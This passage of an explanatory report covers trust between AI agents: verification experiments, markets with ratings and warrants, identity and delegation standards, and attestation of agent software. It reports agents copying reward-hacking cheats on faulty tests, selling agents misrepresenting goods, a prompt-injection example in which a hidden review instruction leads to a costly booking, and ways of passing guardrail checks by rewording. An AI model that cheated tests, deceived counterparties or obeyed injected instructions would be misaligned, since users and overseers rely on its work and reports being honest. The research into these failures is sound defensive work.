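| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when the teammate was reliable. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the Claude models rechecked everyone. The Claude models became more suspicious of a teammate after two wrong answers in a row than after two wrong answers several games apart.

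Checking less is sensible with an honest partner, but a patient cheat could build up a clean record and then exploit the reduced checking. In the savings example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has to keep checking to deter theft. The larger models instead checked less once a teammate had a clean record. The scripted teammate had nothing to gain from being wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much a strategic one could have gained by cheating.

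Constant checking also worked poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever committed to a password, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted one. These results come from only five runs per model with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures. A one-coin check settled the question because the puzzles were simple arithmetic, which is easier to check than whether a hotel exists.

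Models seem able to judge reliability from a track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Agents are easier to mislead when they depend on each other for evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes groups in which each agent held part of the information needed to establish a fact. Honest groups could do so, but one liar with a key piece could make them fail, and the others sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the liar had left. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed and reached the same conclusion, which made a rumour look independently confirmed. The groups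 accepted it more than half the time, even when a judge had access to the original material. So a hotel's agent that asks five others about a customer may learn little if all five got their information from the same place.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that claims agents couldn't verify, such as citations and credentials, influenced them more than forceful wording did. However, those claims came from users, and an agent may defer more to a user than to another agent.

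### Ratings, inspection and money at stake

If agents rarely check for themselves, ratings might do some of the checking for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a kind of rating with other ways to sustain cooperation. The researchers ran six models through four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, for more than 50,000 decisions, and told each agent to maximise its own points. On the scale below, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

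| Arrangement | Average payoff on this scale |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of their past play and of their past partners' play | 23% |
| New partners, with a record of their own past play only | 32% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

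Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with the fuller kind of record, as it can with repetition, mediators and contracts, but the models did not reach that equilibrium. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Extra information about past partners appeared to hurt, although the difference between the two kinds of record is small compared with the variation between games. These records were also complete and accurate, unlike ratings on the open internet, so the experiment probably overstates how well reputation would work there.

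*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which sellers knew the quality of their goods and buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. A seller earned 4 dollars on an honest high-quality item and 6 dollars on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could also back a high-quality claim with a warrant, a deposit of 8 dollars. A buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar and receive the deposit if the claim was false, leaving the seller with a loss of 2 dollars.

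With ratings alone, an average of 46 out of 357 sales per run were of misrepresented goods. With warrants, it was 14 out of 462, and buyers and sellers were both better off. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller showed an intention to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter.

Warrants helped much less when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war. Sellers then cheated about as often with warrants (8.0 sales per run) as without (9.8), though results varied widely. Each condition had only five runs, and every agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The design also combines the buyer's right to verify with a penalty, so it doesn't show the effect of the right to verify alone.

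In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a larger second-hand market with ratings and optional inspections. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market and let one of five models control 20 of the agents for another week, under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or instructions to exploit other traders, for a total of 45 runs.

Ordinary instructions told agents to be truthful and to list only what they owned. Even so, in 15% of the deals that tested sellers agreed to, the platform recorded a sale of an unavailable or overrated item. Instructions to exploit others raised this share to 33% overall and to 55% for GPT-5.4.

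In 356 of the 370 bad sales under the exploitative instructions, buyers had inspected the item before confirming. They may have confirmed mainly because the simulator had no physical goods to look at, and its inspection tool returned the quality value stored with the listing. The researchers therefore recalculated the results, assuming that an inspection would have revealed the problem and that the buyer would have walked away. On that assumption, exploitation raised average weekly earnings only from 17.65 to 18.18 dollars per agent. This suggests that a reliable inspection, which no buyer in the experiment had, would be valuable.

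The most common problem that no single buyer could have spotted was a seller promising one item to several people. In the 30-day markets, 353 such promises reached buyers and 350 went through. Each conversation looks fine by itself, so finding the conflict takes a record of all the seller's commitments. Buyers and sellers also made 282 claims about their own reputation that the platform's records didn't support, and no other agent acted on any of them. Wang and colleagues don't establish whether the other agents had checked the profiles or just ignored the claims.

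None of these studies runs the same market with and without a working right to inspect. That is probably the most useful missing experiment.

### Seeing a teammate cheat

Agents can copy what they see other agents do, as well as judge it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat the tests and to report any problem that couldn't be solved as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

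Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's code, with each submission automatically labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most other models moved in the same direction. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

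Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far a cheat spreads evidently depends a lot on the task, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap between 44% and 2%.

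The most important finding for verification is that agents often copied a cheat even after the system had caught it. Most agents still copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) still cheated.

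One explanation is that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. Rejecting it withdraws the permission but leaves the working code in the record. The rejection changed the label but not the visible tests, so any agent that ran them would still see the cheat pass. The agents also had little to lose, since they faced no lasting penalty of the kind a company or bank could impose. The result therefore shows only that detecting a violation and publishing the verdict is weak enforcement when the method stays visible and still works, not that enforcement fails.

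This complicates the case for transparent records, because a public log of how agents cheated hotels would help hotels defend themselves but might also teach other agents to cheat. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

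Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found similar copying but a very different ranking of models. They trained small open-weight models until these cheated on coding tests, then gave their code to 14 other models as reference material. When given ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Knowing which company made a model is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will copy misconduct.

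How far cheating spread also depended on the form of the cheat. Claude Opus 4.7's cheating rate was 19% when it was shown ten examples of a cheat that ended the tests early. A file that looked like an ordinary part of the testing setup spread much further. Fewer cheats got through when the agent that wrote the code or a separate agent reviewed it, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

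### From simulated teams to deployed agents

The exact percentages in these experiments probably won't carry over to deployed agents, because small changes in wording had large effects and deployed agents' instructions will differ from these by much more than a sentence. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Team agents with an empty record and no such statement cheated in 4 of 68.

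The social setting also differs. Most of the agents here were teammates, or players in a game that one group of researchers designed, and they often ran on the same model. A hotel's agent has less reason to trust a traveller's agent than teammates have to trust each other. It also represents a company that can be sued, which might make it more careful than an agent playing for points. But strangers on the internet can adapt to whatever checks they meet, and hardly any of these experiments included an opponent that did.

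Agents' tendency to accept claims without checking them is the laboratory finding most likely to apply more widely, because it also appears outside the laboratory. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten cases in which agents in a live system claimed to have fixed code. Four of the claims failed, though ten claims from one system are far too few to estimate a general rate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, agents often confirmed and built on each other's unchecked claims, and later tried signing messages to show who had written them.

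## Published specifications: agent identity and delegated authority

Signing a message, as agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident tried to do, is useful only if the receiver can find out whose key made the signature and what the key's holder is allowed to do. Agents inside one company can settle this among themselves, but agents from different companies need a specification of what each side must send and check. Dozens of these specifications now exist for agents. Most are proposals, and many extend login systems that ordinary software has used for years.

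### One request, step by step

Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure covers the whole path of a request between two companies. Suppose that the company operating the traveller's agent and the hotel group have both adopted it. Each runs a certificate authority for its own agents, and the two companies exchange the public keys of those authorities. They share nothing else beforehand. A request then goes through these steps:

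1. The traveller's agent asks for a refundable room on 3 March, signs the request with its private key and attaches its certificate.
2. A checkpoint in front of the hotel's agent receives the request. The checkpoint is ordinary code outside the language model, so no clever wording can persuade it. It refuses any request without a key.
3. The checkpoint runs the signature, identifier and certificate checks from the first section.
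4. It compares the model, tools and instructions that are running with the approved versions, a simple form of attestation.
5. The hotel's agent starts work. Each time it tries to read or change a database, the checkpoint applies fixed rules about what this sender may cause to happen.
6. The checkpoint adds a signed entry to the hotel group's log for each action it allows.

Step 5 would cause a problem for a hotel. In the prototype, which simulates offices that keep student records, a request from another organisation may read records but never change them. This sensibly prevents an outsider from having a student marked as graduated. But a booking changes the hotel's records, so the same rule would block every booking requested by an outside agent. The hotel needs a more specific rule, such as letting this agent reserve one room for up to 400 dollars, and evidence that the traveller granted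 that authority.

### How the checks did against attacks

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks on agents running on five language models. They ran five phrasings of each attack three times on each model, for 75 attempts per attack. They added the checks one group at a time. The table shows some attacks that a particular check targets.

| Attack | Stopped before the check | Stopped after it |
|---|---|---|
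| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| The certificate comes from an unrecognised authority | 56% | 100% |
| An authority vouches for a company that isn't its own | 75% | 100% |
| Somebody edits the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| A compromised partner sends poisoned material | 37% | 93% |
| Somebody resubmits a transaction that already went through | 15% | 75% |
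| Another organisation orders a change to the records | 16% | 71% |

Without a check, an attack failed only when the language model happened to refuse, and models differed widely in how often they did. The last two rows stay below 100% because the rules apply only to particular database calls. For instance, the rule against repeated transactions checks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

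The share stopped rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, and from 40% to 80% across the 11 that the researchers ran at every stage. These averages depend on which attacks the designers chose, and they built most of the checks to stop a particular attack on the list. Including more attacks that no check targets would have given a much lower figure. The checks did little harm to normal work, as agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them. They also took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

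The prototype has weaknesses even where it scored 100%. It stores a certificate's expiry date outside the part that the authority signs, so somebody who can edit the certificate could set a later date. Nguyen and Husain also didn't measure how long a company would take to recover from a stolen key by revoking the old certificate, telling every partner and issuing a new one.

### What a name is attached to

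The identifier in this design is the hash of a key, so nobody has to issue it and only someone with the key can use it. But if the hotel's agent had to replace a stolen key, its identifier would change and it would lose its old reputation.

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) forbids this kind of identifier. In that proposal, an issuer assigns each agent a name, which the agent keeps when its key changes. The drawback is that everyone depends on the issuer to keep accurate records and never give one agent's name to another.

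An agent could also be identified by a domain name. A hotel that already owns a web address could put its agent's name under it, and a traveller who knows the hotel's website would recognise the agent. But whoever controls the domain controls the name, and a fraudster can register a domain for a hotel that doesn't exist. The Agent Name Service, a proposal of this kind, would provide a registry where agents could look one another up and verify what they find.

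The main specifications differ in what they tie together:

| Specification | What it ties together | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A registered name and the agent that answers to it | Proposal |
| Agent2Agent agent card | A description of an agent and the key that signed the description | Published protocol |
| OAuth access token | A permission and the software that may use it | In wide use |
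| SPIFFE | A running program and a name issued by the infrastructure it runs on | In production use |
| WIMSE credentials | A running program's identity and its key, across several systems | Drafts, unfinished in July 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | A web request and the key of the bot that sent it | In development in a working group |

An agent card in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, lists what an agent offers and how to reach it. The card's signature shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that the protocol leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other specifications. A signed card could therefore contain false claims, such as a description of a hotel that doesn't exist.

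OAuth lets somebody give an application access to, for example, their calendar without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, which the application shows to the calendar. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a thief can use as easily as the owner. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. An OAuth mechanism called DPoP ties a token to a key and requires the holder to prove possession of the key each time they use the token, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

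SPIFFE gives names to running programs, often called workloads. The infrastructure inspects a program before issuing it a short-lived credential, so the program doesn't need a long-lived password stored in a file. WIMSE, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, is extending the idea across systems. In IETF notes from a July 2026 meeting, one editor's summary is that OAuth works between domains of trust and WIMSE works inside them. In the hotel case, the traveller's agent would present an OAuth token to the hotel, and the hotel's pricing and reservations agents would use WIMSE credentials with each other.

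Web Bot Auth has a bot sign its web requests so that a site can tell a declared agent from an anonymous script. The x401 protocol covers the link between an agent and a person with a verified identity.

*AI Identity* rates SPIFFE and WIMSE together as ready for use, but only for identity, and rates OAuth and Agent2Agent as partial answers. These ratings are fair overall but too generous to WIMSE, whose drafts were still changing months later. Companies also lag behind the specifications. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations treating agents as identities in their own right at 21.9%, and the share running them on shared keys at 45.6%. Anyone who holds a shared key can use it, so it can't show which agent did what.

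### Too many drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates it, and a working group may discuss it without adopting it. At a meeting of the OAuth working group in June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, which he had asked Claude to find and sort. Seven concerned delegation, and several authors were competing for the same abbreviation. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that Fletcher asked how many of the drafts anyone had deployed and how many AI had written. One participant said that AAuth, a proposal outside the existing OAuth design, had three deployments.

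Some participants wanted small extensions that companies could use soon, and others thought the infrastructure needed an overhaul that could take nearly a decade. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. The draft, whose contributors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to agents without inventing a new protocol. It treats an agent as one more workload, which works well for identifying the program making a call. But unlike ordinary workloads, agents can choose their own next steps and hand part of their job to helpers they have just created.

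### Passing authority down a chain

Suppose the traveller lets the agent spend up to 400 dollars on a room and meals. The agent starts a subagent to book dinner at the hotel and authorizes it to spend up to 150 dollars of that. The restaurant's agent, the verifier, has to decide whether to accept a prepaid booking for 120 dollars.

| | Traveller to agent | Agent to subagent | Subagent's request |
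|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 400 dollars | Up to 150 dollars | 120 dollars |
| Purpose | Room and meals | Meals | Dinner |
| Time limit | 4 March | 3 March, 11 p.m. | 3 March, 6 p.m. |

Authority may only shrink, so every entry has to fit inside the entry to its left. If the subagent received 150 dollars for "anything", the chain would fail on purpose even though the amount is fine. With OAuth's token exchange, the process could run as follows:

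1. The traveller approves the grant at an authorisation server. The server issues a token that names the traveller as principal and the agent as the party acting for them.
2. The subagent shows the server the agent's token along with evidence of its own identity, and asks for 150 dollars for meals.
3. The server compares the request with the original grant and refuses anything wider. It then issues a narrower token, which names the subagent as the acting party and keeps the agent's name nested inside.
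4. The subagent sends the restaurant the new token and proves that it holds the matching key. The restaurant checks the server's signature, the key, the dates and the amount.

A subagent that changed the amount from $150 to $300 would invalidate the server's signature. Plain OAuth permissions are often broad labels that don't specify dollar amounts, so including the amount requires an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows detailed conditions.

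McGuinness adds that the server may list an agent in the chain only if that agent presented evidence of its identity at that step. An agent's name also stays in the token of every helper it starts, so it can't remove itself from the record by creating helpers. If the hotel later finds that one agent was compromised, it can search for all the bookings that trace back to that agent.

Lowering the spending limit at each delegation doesn't cap total spending. The traveller's agent could create four subagents and give each a limit of 150 dollars. Each delegation would pass the check, because 150 is less than the agent's own limit of 400, but together the subagents could spend 600. To prevent this, a single party, such as the traveller's bank or the authorisation server, has to keep a running total. The restaurant can't compute that total from the token it sees.

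The restaurant in this example also has to trust the server's comparison. It could ask to see every link and compare them itself, but then it would learn that the traveller has 400 dollars to spend and could set its price accordingly. Having the server do the comparison keeps the limit private but adds a party that both sides must trust.

That party is hard to find when the agents belong to strangers. McGuinness's guarantee covers only the steps that servers process under the same rules. If the subagent runs on another company's platform and uses a different server, the outcome depends on the two companies' trust policies. Otsuka and colleagues consider the central gap in accountability to be the lack of a deployed standard for checking multi-step chains. Agent Trust Infrastructure doesn't fill this gap. Its simulation routes every call through one checkpoint, so Nguyen and Husain needed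 no delegation tokens and tested none.

### The software or the running copy

An OAuth client identifier identifies a registered application. This rarely causes confusion for a calendar app, but an agent platform may register once and then run thousands of agents, one for each customer or task, under the same identifier. If one agent misbehaves, a hotel receiving its requests has to block all of the platform's customers or none.

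The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed agent identity in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) says that engineers have not always been precise about whether an identifier names a piece of software or one instance of it. The same confusion had come up at the June meeting, where one participant complained that people used different words for the same thing and were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

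An identifier for the software lasts, so a reputation can build up around it. Existing OAuth systems already use this kind of identifier, and it reveals less about the customer than one for each running copy. An identifier for each running copy lets the hotel limit, investigate or block one agent without affecting the others. But a copy that exists for a single booking will never have a track record, and the platform can replace a blocked copy by starting another.

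In McGuinness's proposal, the token keeps the platform's identifier and adds a name for the instance that stays the same for the instance's lifetime. The issuer may also include which model the instance mainly uses. If that model changes, the issuer must renew this evidence before the instance gets further tokens. However, renewing an existing token without fresh evidence repeats the old information, so a verifier may read an outdated description.

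How far the instance name can be trusted depends on who vouches for it. Often the platform itself does, so the hotel is relying on the platform's own records. A separate company could vouch instead, or the evidence could come from hardware. McGuinness prohibits a platform from presenting its own word as either of these, but a dishonest platform could ignore the rule.

Using two identifiers is probably better than using one, but the hotel may need neither. Flanagan points out that a service learns little about whether to allow a request from knowing which software sent it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. If the traveller has already paid for the room in full, proof of payment may be enough.

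### What governments have done so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the largest public consultation on these questions. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them. People who answer NIST consultations often sell or maintain those standards, so this preference is better evidence of what the industry is prepared to build than of what would work best.

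The NCCoE has posted a summary of the comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and is accepting further feedback with no deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) describes an earlier plan that covered agents inside enterprises but not external agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since decided to cover consumers' agents too, which brings the project closer to the hotel case.

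*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten voluntary principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). An agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and should record its actions where the agent can't alter them. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory.

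Other governments have mostly worked on identity for people. The European Union requires digital identity wallets, but designed them for citizens. Otsuka and colleagues list draft Chinese rules that prohibit using virtual humans to get past authentication. Their April 2026 survey found no jurisdiction with a framework for who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

### The case for an accountable principal behind every agent

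The gap in liability is the best argument for requiring every agent to have a person or company that can answer for what it does. An agent has nothing to lose, because if somebody switches it off, a copy can start a minute later under a new name. Penalties can only work on a principal that has money, a reputation or a licence at stake. Laboratory results support this. Detecting cheats didn't stop Vaid's agents from copying them when detection had no lasting consequences, while sellers that had put down a deposit cheated much less in the market that Lei and colleagues studied.

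Disputes are another reason to give agents their own credentials. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds its budget. Deciding who pays requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. At present many people give their agent their password. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, so nobody can later show who acted. A separate credential for the agent, naming the user or operator behind it, removes that ambiguity. The user can then disown a purchase the agent had no authority to make, and the hotel can hold the user to an authorized one.

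The binding also makes Sybil attacks harder, because a verifier can learn that one company is responsible for all the agents that praise a hotel. It has to cover every agent, because the agents that would drop it are the ones that most need to be bound. McGuinness applies this reasoning within OAuth. Once a platform registers for the scheme, the server must reject token requests that lack evidence of the agent instance, with narrow exceptions. Otherwise an agent could omit the evidence, receive an ordinary token and escape attribution unnoticed.

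None of this requires the hotel to know the traveller's name, if a third party holds it as Chan and colleagues suggested.

The hardest objection is that, in practice, a universal identity rule would burden honest users and stop only careless criminals. A person who runs an agent at home has no issuer, while the people most likely to cause harm can borrow or buy an identity or set up a shell company abroad. The rule would also reduce privacy, since a lasting link between agents and people would let services combine what they know about a person's health, job search or finances.

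The case for requiring an accountable principal depends on what the agent wants to do. It is strong for credit card bookings, contracts and access to medical records, which can cause harm that only shows up later. Reading a public price list doesn't carry that risk, and a deposit can replace a name if it covers the whole loss. The argument therefore supports a general ability to prove accountability, which verifiers would demand when the possible loss is large, more than it supports requiring agents to show an identity in every interaction.

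### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a perfect credential shows who a party is and what it is allowed to do, but not its purpose. Otsuka and colleagues note that SPIFFE can prove that a trusted process is running but not what the process will do next. An agent's purpose can also change during a task, because its model reads web pages, emails and messages from other agents, any of which may contain instructions from somebody trying to take over the agent. This attack is called prompt injection.

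Agent Trust Infrastructure reports that identity checks did little to help agents resist prompt injection. The agents resisted 51% of attempts without any defence and 52% with all the blocking checks on. Resistance depended almost entirely on the language model, since two of the five models never resisted and another did so 93% of the time. All five are small or old by late 2026 standards, so newer models may do better, but that improvement would not come from the checks.

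Suppose the traveller's agent reads a hotel review containing a hidden instruction to book the most expensive non-refundable suite. The agent signs a request for a suite at 395 dollars. The agent's key is genuine, its certificate is valid, nobody has changed its software, and the price is within the limit. The hotel's checkpoint would accept the booking, and so would any other checkpoint that relied on the same evidence.

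A more exact grant, such as "refundable room", would have helped because it excludes the suite and a fixed rule can enforce it. No grant covers everything a traveller cares about, however, so what they permitted can still differ from what they wanted. To close this gap, the identity company iProov has released open-source software that asks the person to approve a specific action with a live face scan, which an agent with a stolen password couldn't supply. The scan is evidence of consent only if the person pays attention. A traveller might look carefully at one request to pay 395 dollars, but probably not at the twentieth request of the day. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex, as they have done with repeated login prompts from attackers.

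## Prototypes: proving which software an agent runs

A valid credential shows who holds a key, but the holder can run any software with it. Nguyen and Husain caught a swapped model by comparing it directly with the approved one, which worked only because their whole simulation ran in one process. A traveller's agent cannot look inside the hotel's server, so it has to rely on a report from that server, and the host could fake an ordinary report. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign the report with a key that the host is not supposed to reach.

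### How remote attestation works

The technique relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor or cloud machine whose contents the host cannot read or change unnoticed. Some of these environments, called enclaves, hold a single program, and others hold an entire virtual machine. If the hotel's agent runs in one, an exchange with the traveller's agent goes like this:

1. The host loads the agent's program into the trusted execution environment.
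2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The traveller's agent asks for a refundable room, and the program produces an offer.
4. The program hashes the request and the offer together and asks the hardware for a report. The report contains the measurement and this second hash.
5. The hardware signs the report.
6. The traveller's agent checks the signature and the certificates that link the signing key to the chip maker or cloud provider.
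7. It compares the measurement with the hash of the published code, and the second hash with the messages that it actually sent and received.

The measurement no longer matches if the booking platform changes the program, and neither does the second hash if the platform changes the offer from 380 dollars to 420. The traveller's agent can trust the second hash because the code that computes it is part of the measured program, so anyone can read the code and confirm that it hashes the real messages. The agent can also include a fresh random number in its request to stop the platform from reusing an earlier report for the same question.

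The host can still switch the machine off or hold back messages. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, notes that no design can guarantee availability against someone who controls the power switch.

The standard vocabulary comes from IETF's *RFC 9334*, which sets out an architecture called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). It separates checking the evidence from acting on the result:

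| Role | What it does | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine running the hotel's agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the Attester's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | The publisher of the agent's code |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those hashes | A checking service |
| Relying Party | Decides whether to go ahead | The traveller's agent |

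The traveller's agent could check the evidence itself, but the evidence is complicated, so a specialist service usually does it. In RATS's "passport" model, the hotel's machine obtains a signed result from such a service and shows it to every customer. In the "background-check" model, the traveller's agent receives the evidence and sends it to a service it has chosen. The passport model saves work, but the result can become outdated and the hotel chooses the service.

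### Proving that a safety filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied remote attestation to the narrow claim that an agent runs a guardrail, a program that screens its messages or actions. Developers often advertise this, and users have no way to check. The researchers put an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves measure the wrapper before the developer's agent loads. The proof covers only the wrapper and the messages, so the agent's instructions stay private.

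The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source, running on GPT-5.1. The team also deployed it as a Telegram bot that anyone chatting with it could ask for a proof. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch exactly these changes, so the result shows that the team assembled the pieces correctly but gives little evidence of how the system would hold up against a skilled attacker.

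The delays were modest:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Inside the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a message for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply (content test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking a reply's facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply (facts test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5, so most of the delay came from the encryption and network relays that an enclave needs. The times varied widely between messages, so the percentages are rough.

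The bigger cost was the machine, at 19.2 cents an hour, or about $138 over 30 days. A machine that could run the agent without an enclave cost 1.04 cents an hour, or about $7.50 over 30 days. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The increase would be much smaller for an operator that already rents a machine that size.

### What a valid proof is worth

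The content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe text, so it missed 46% of the unsafe messages. Each missed message could still carry a valid proof that the guardrail had examined it, and better cryptography would not improve the guardrail's recall.

The published accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a proof that a message passed the guardrail should lower a verifier's estimate of the risk. They imply that about 22% of the test messages were unsafe, compared with 13% of those the guardrail passed. If the guardrail caught 95% of unsafe messages, with the same rate of false alarms, fewer than 2% of the messages it passed would be unsafe.

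These figures are for messages that nobody had tailored to the guardrail. The guardrail's code has to be public for others to check its hash, so a malicious developer can test messages against it privately and send only those that pass. If every rewording had an independent 46% chance of passing, five attempts per message would get 95% of unsafe messages through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that verifiers accept only guardrails that have held up in public testing, and warn developers against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

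### Attesting an agent made of many parts

A guardrail is one program, but an agent's behaviour depends on its code, its model, any adapter that fine-tunes the model, and the policies that limit it. Different companies may supply each part. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built Omega, a system that attests all these parts. It runs the agents and the model on an AMD confidential virtual machine connected to an Nvidia H100 chip that has its own attestation.

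Measuring everything takes a long time:

| Part | Time to attest |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s |
| Model | 15.6 s |
| Agent | 1.6 s |
| User's input and the result | about 0.2 s |

Omega avoids repeating most of this by using what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The processor measures a small monitor program, which measures each further layer of software before loading it. On first contact, the user sends a random number, and the machine returns a signed report containing that number, the hash of the Nvidia chip's report and the hash of a new public key. The user can then encrypt requests with the key so that only the attested machine can read them.

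When somebody first uses an agent, Omega measures the agent's code, model, adapter and policy and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these with the stored measurements. Attestation for ten requests would therefore take about 28 seconds instead of more than four minutes.

In tests on web tasks, Omega took 7% longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. It was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential machine. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends measuring, so the true overhead is higher, especially on an agent's first request.

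Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to check the protocol against an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. They proved that a user who accepts a report can trust that a genuine Omega machine computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it applies more to the design than to the prototype. The prototype lacked the hardware isolation meant to separate agents from one another and from the system that supervises them, and the tests ran without the layer-by-layer measurement at start-up. The researchers estimate that the isolation would slow agents by at most 0.03%, but nobody has tested whether it would hold against a hostile agent.

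### Two agents attesting to each other

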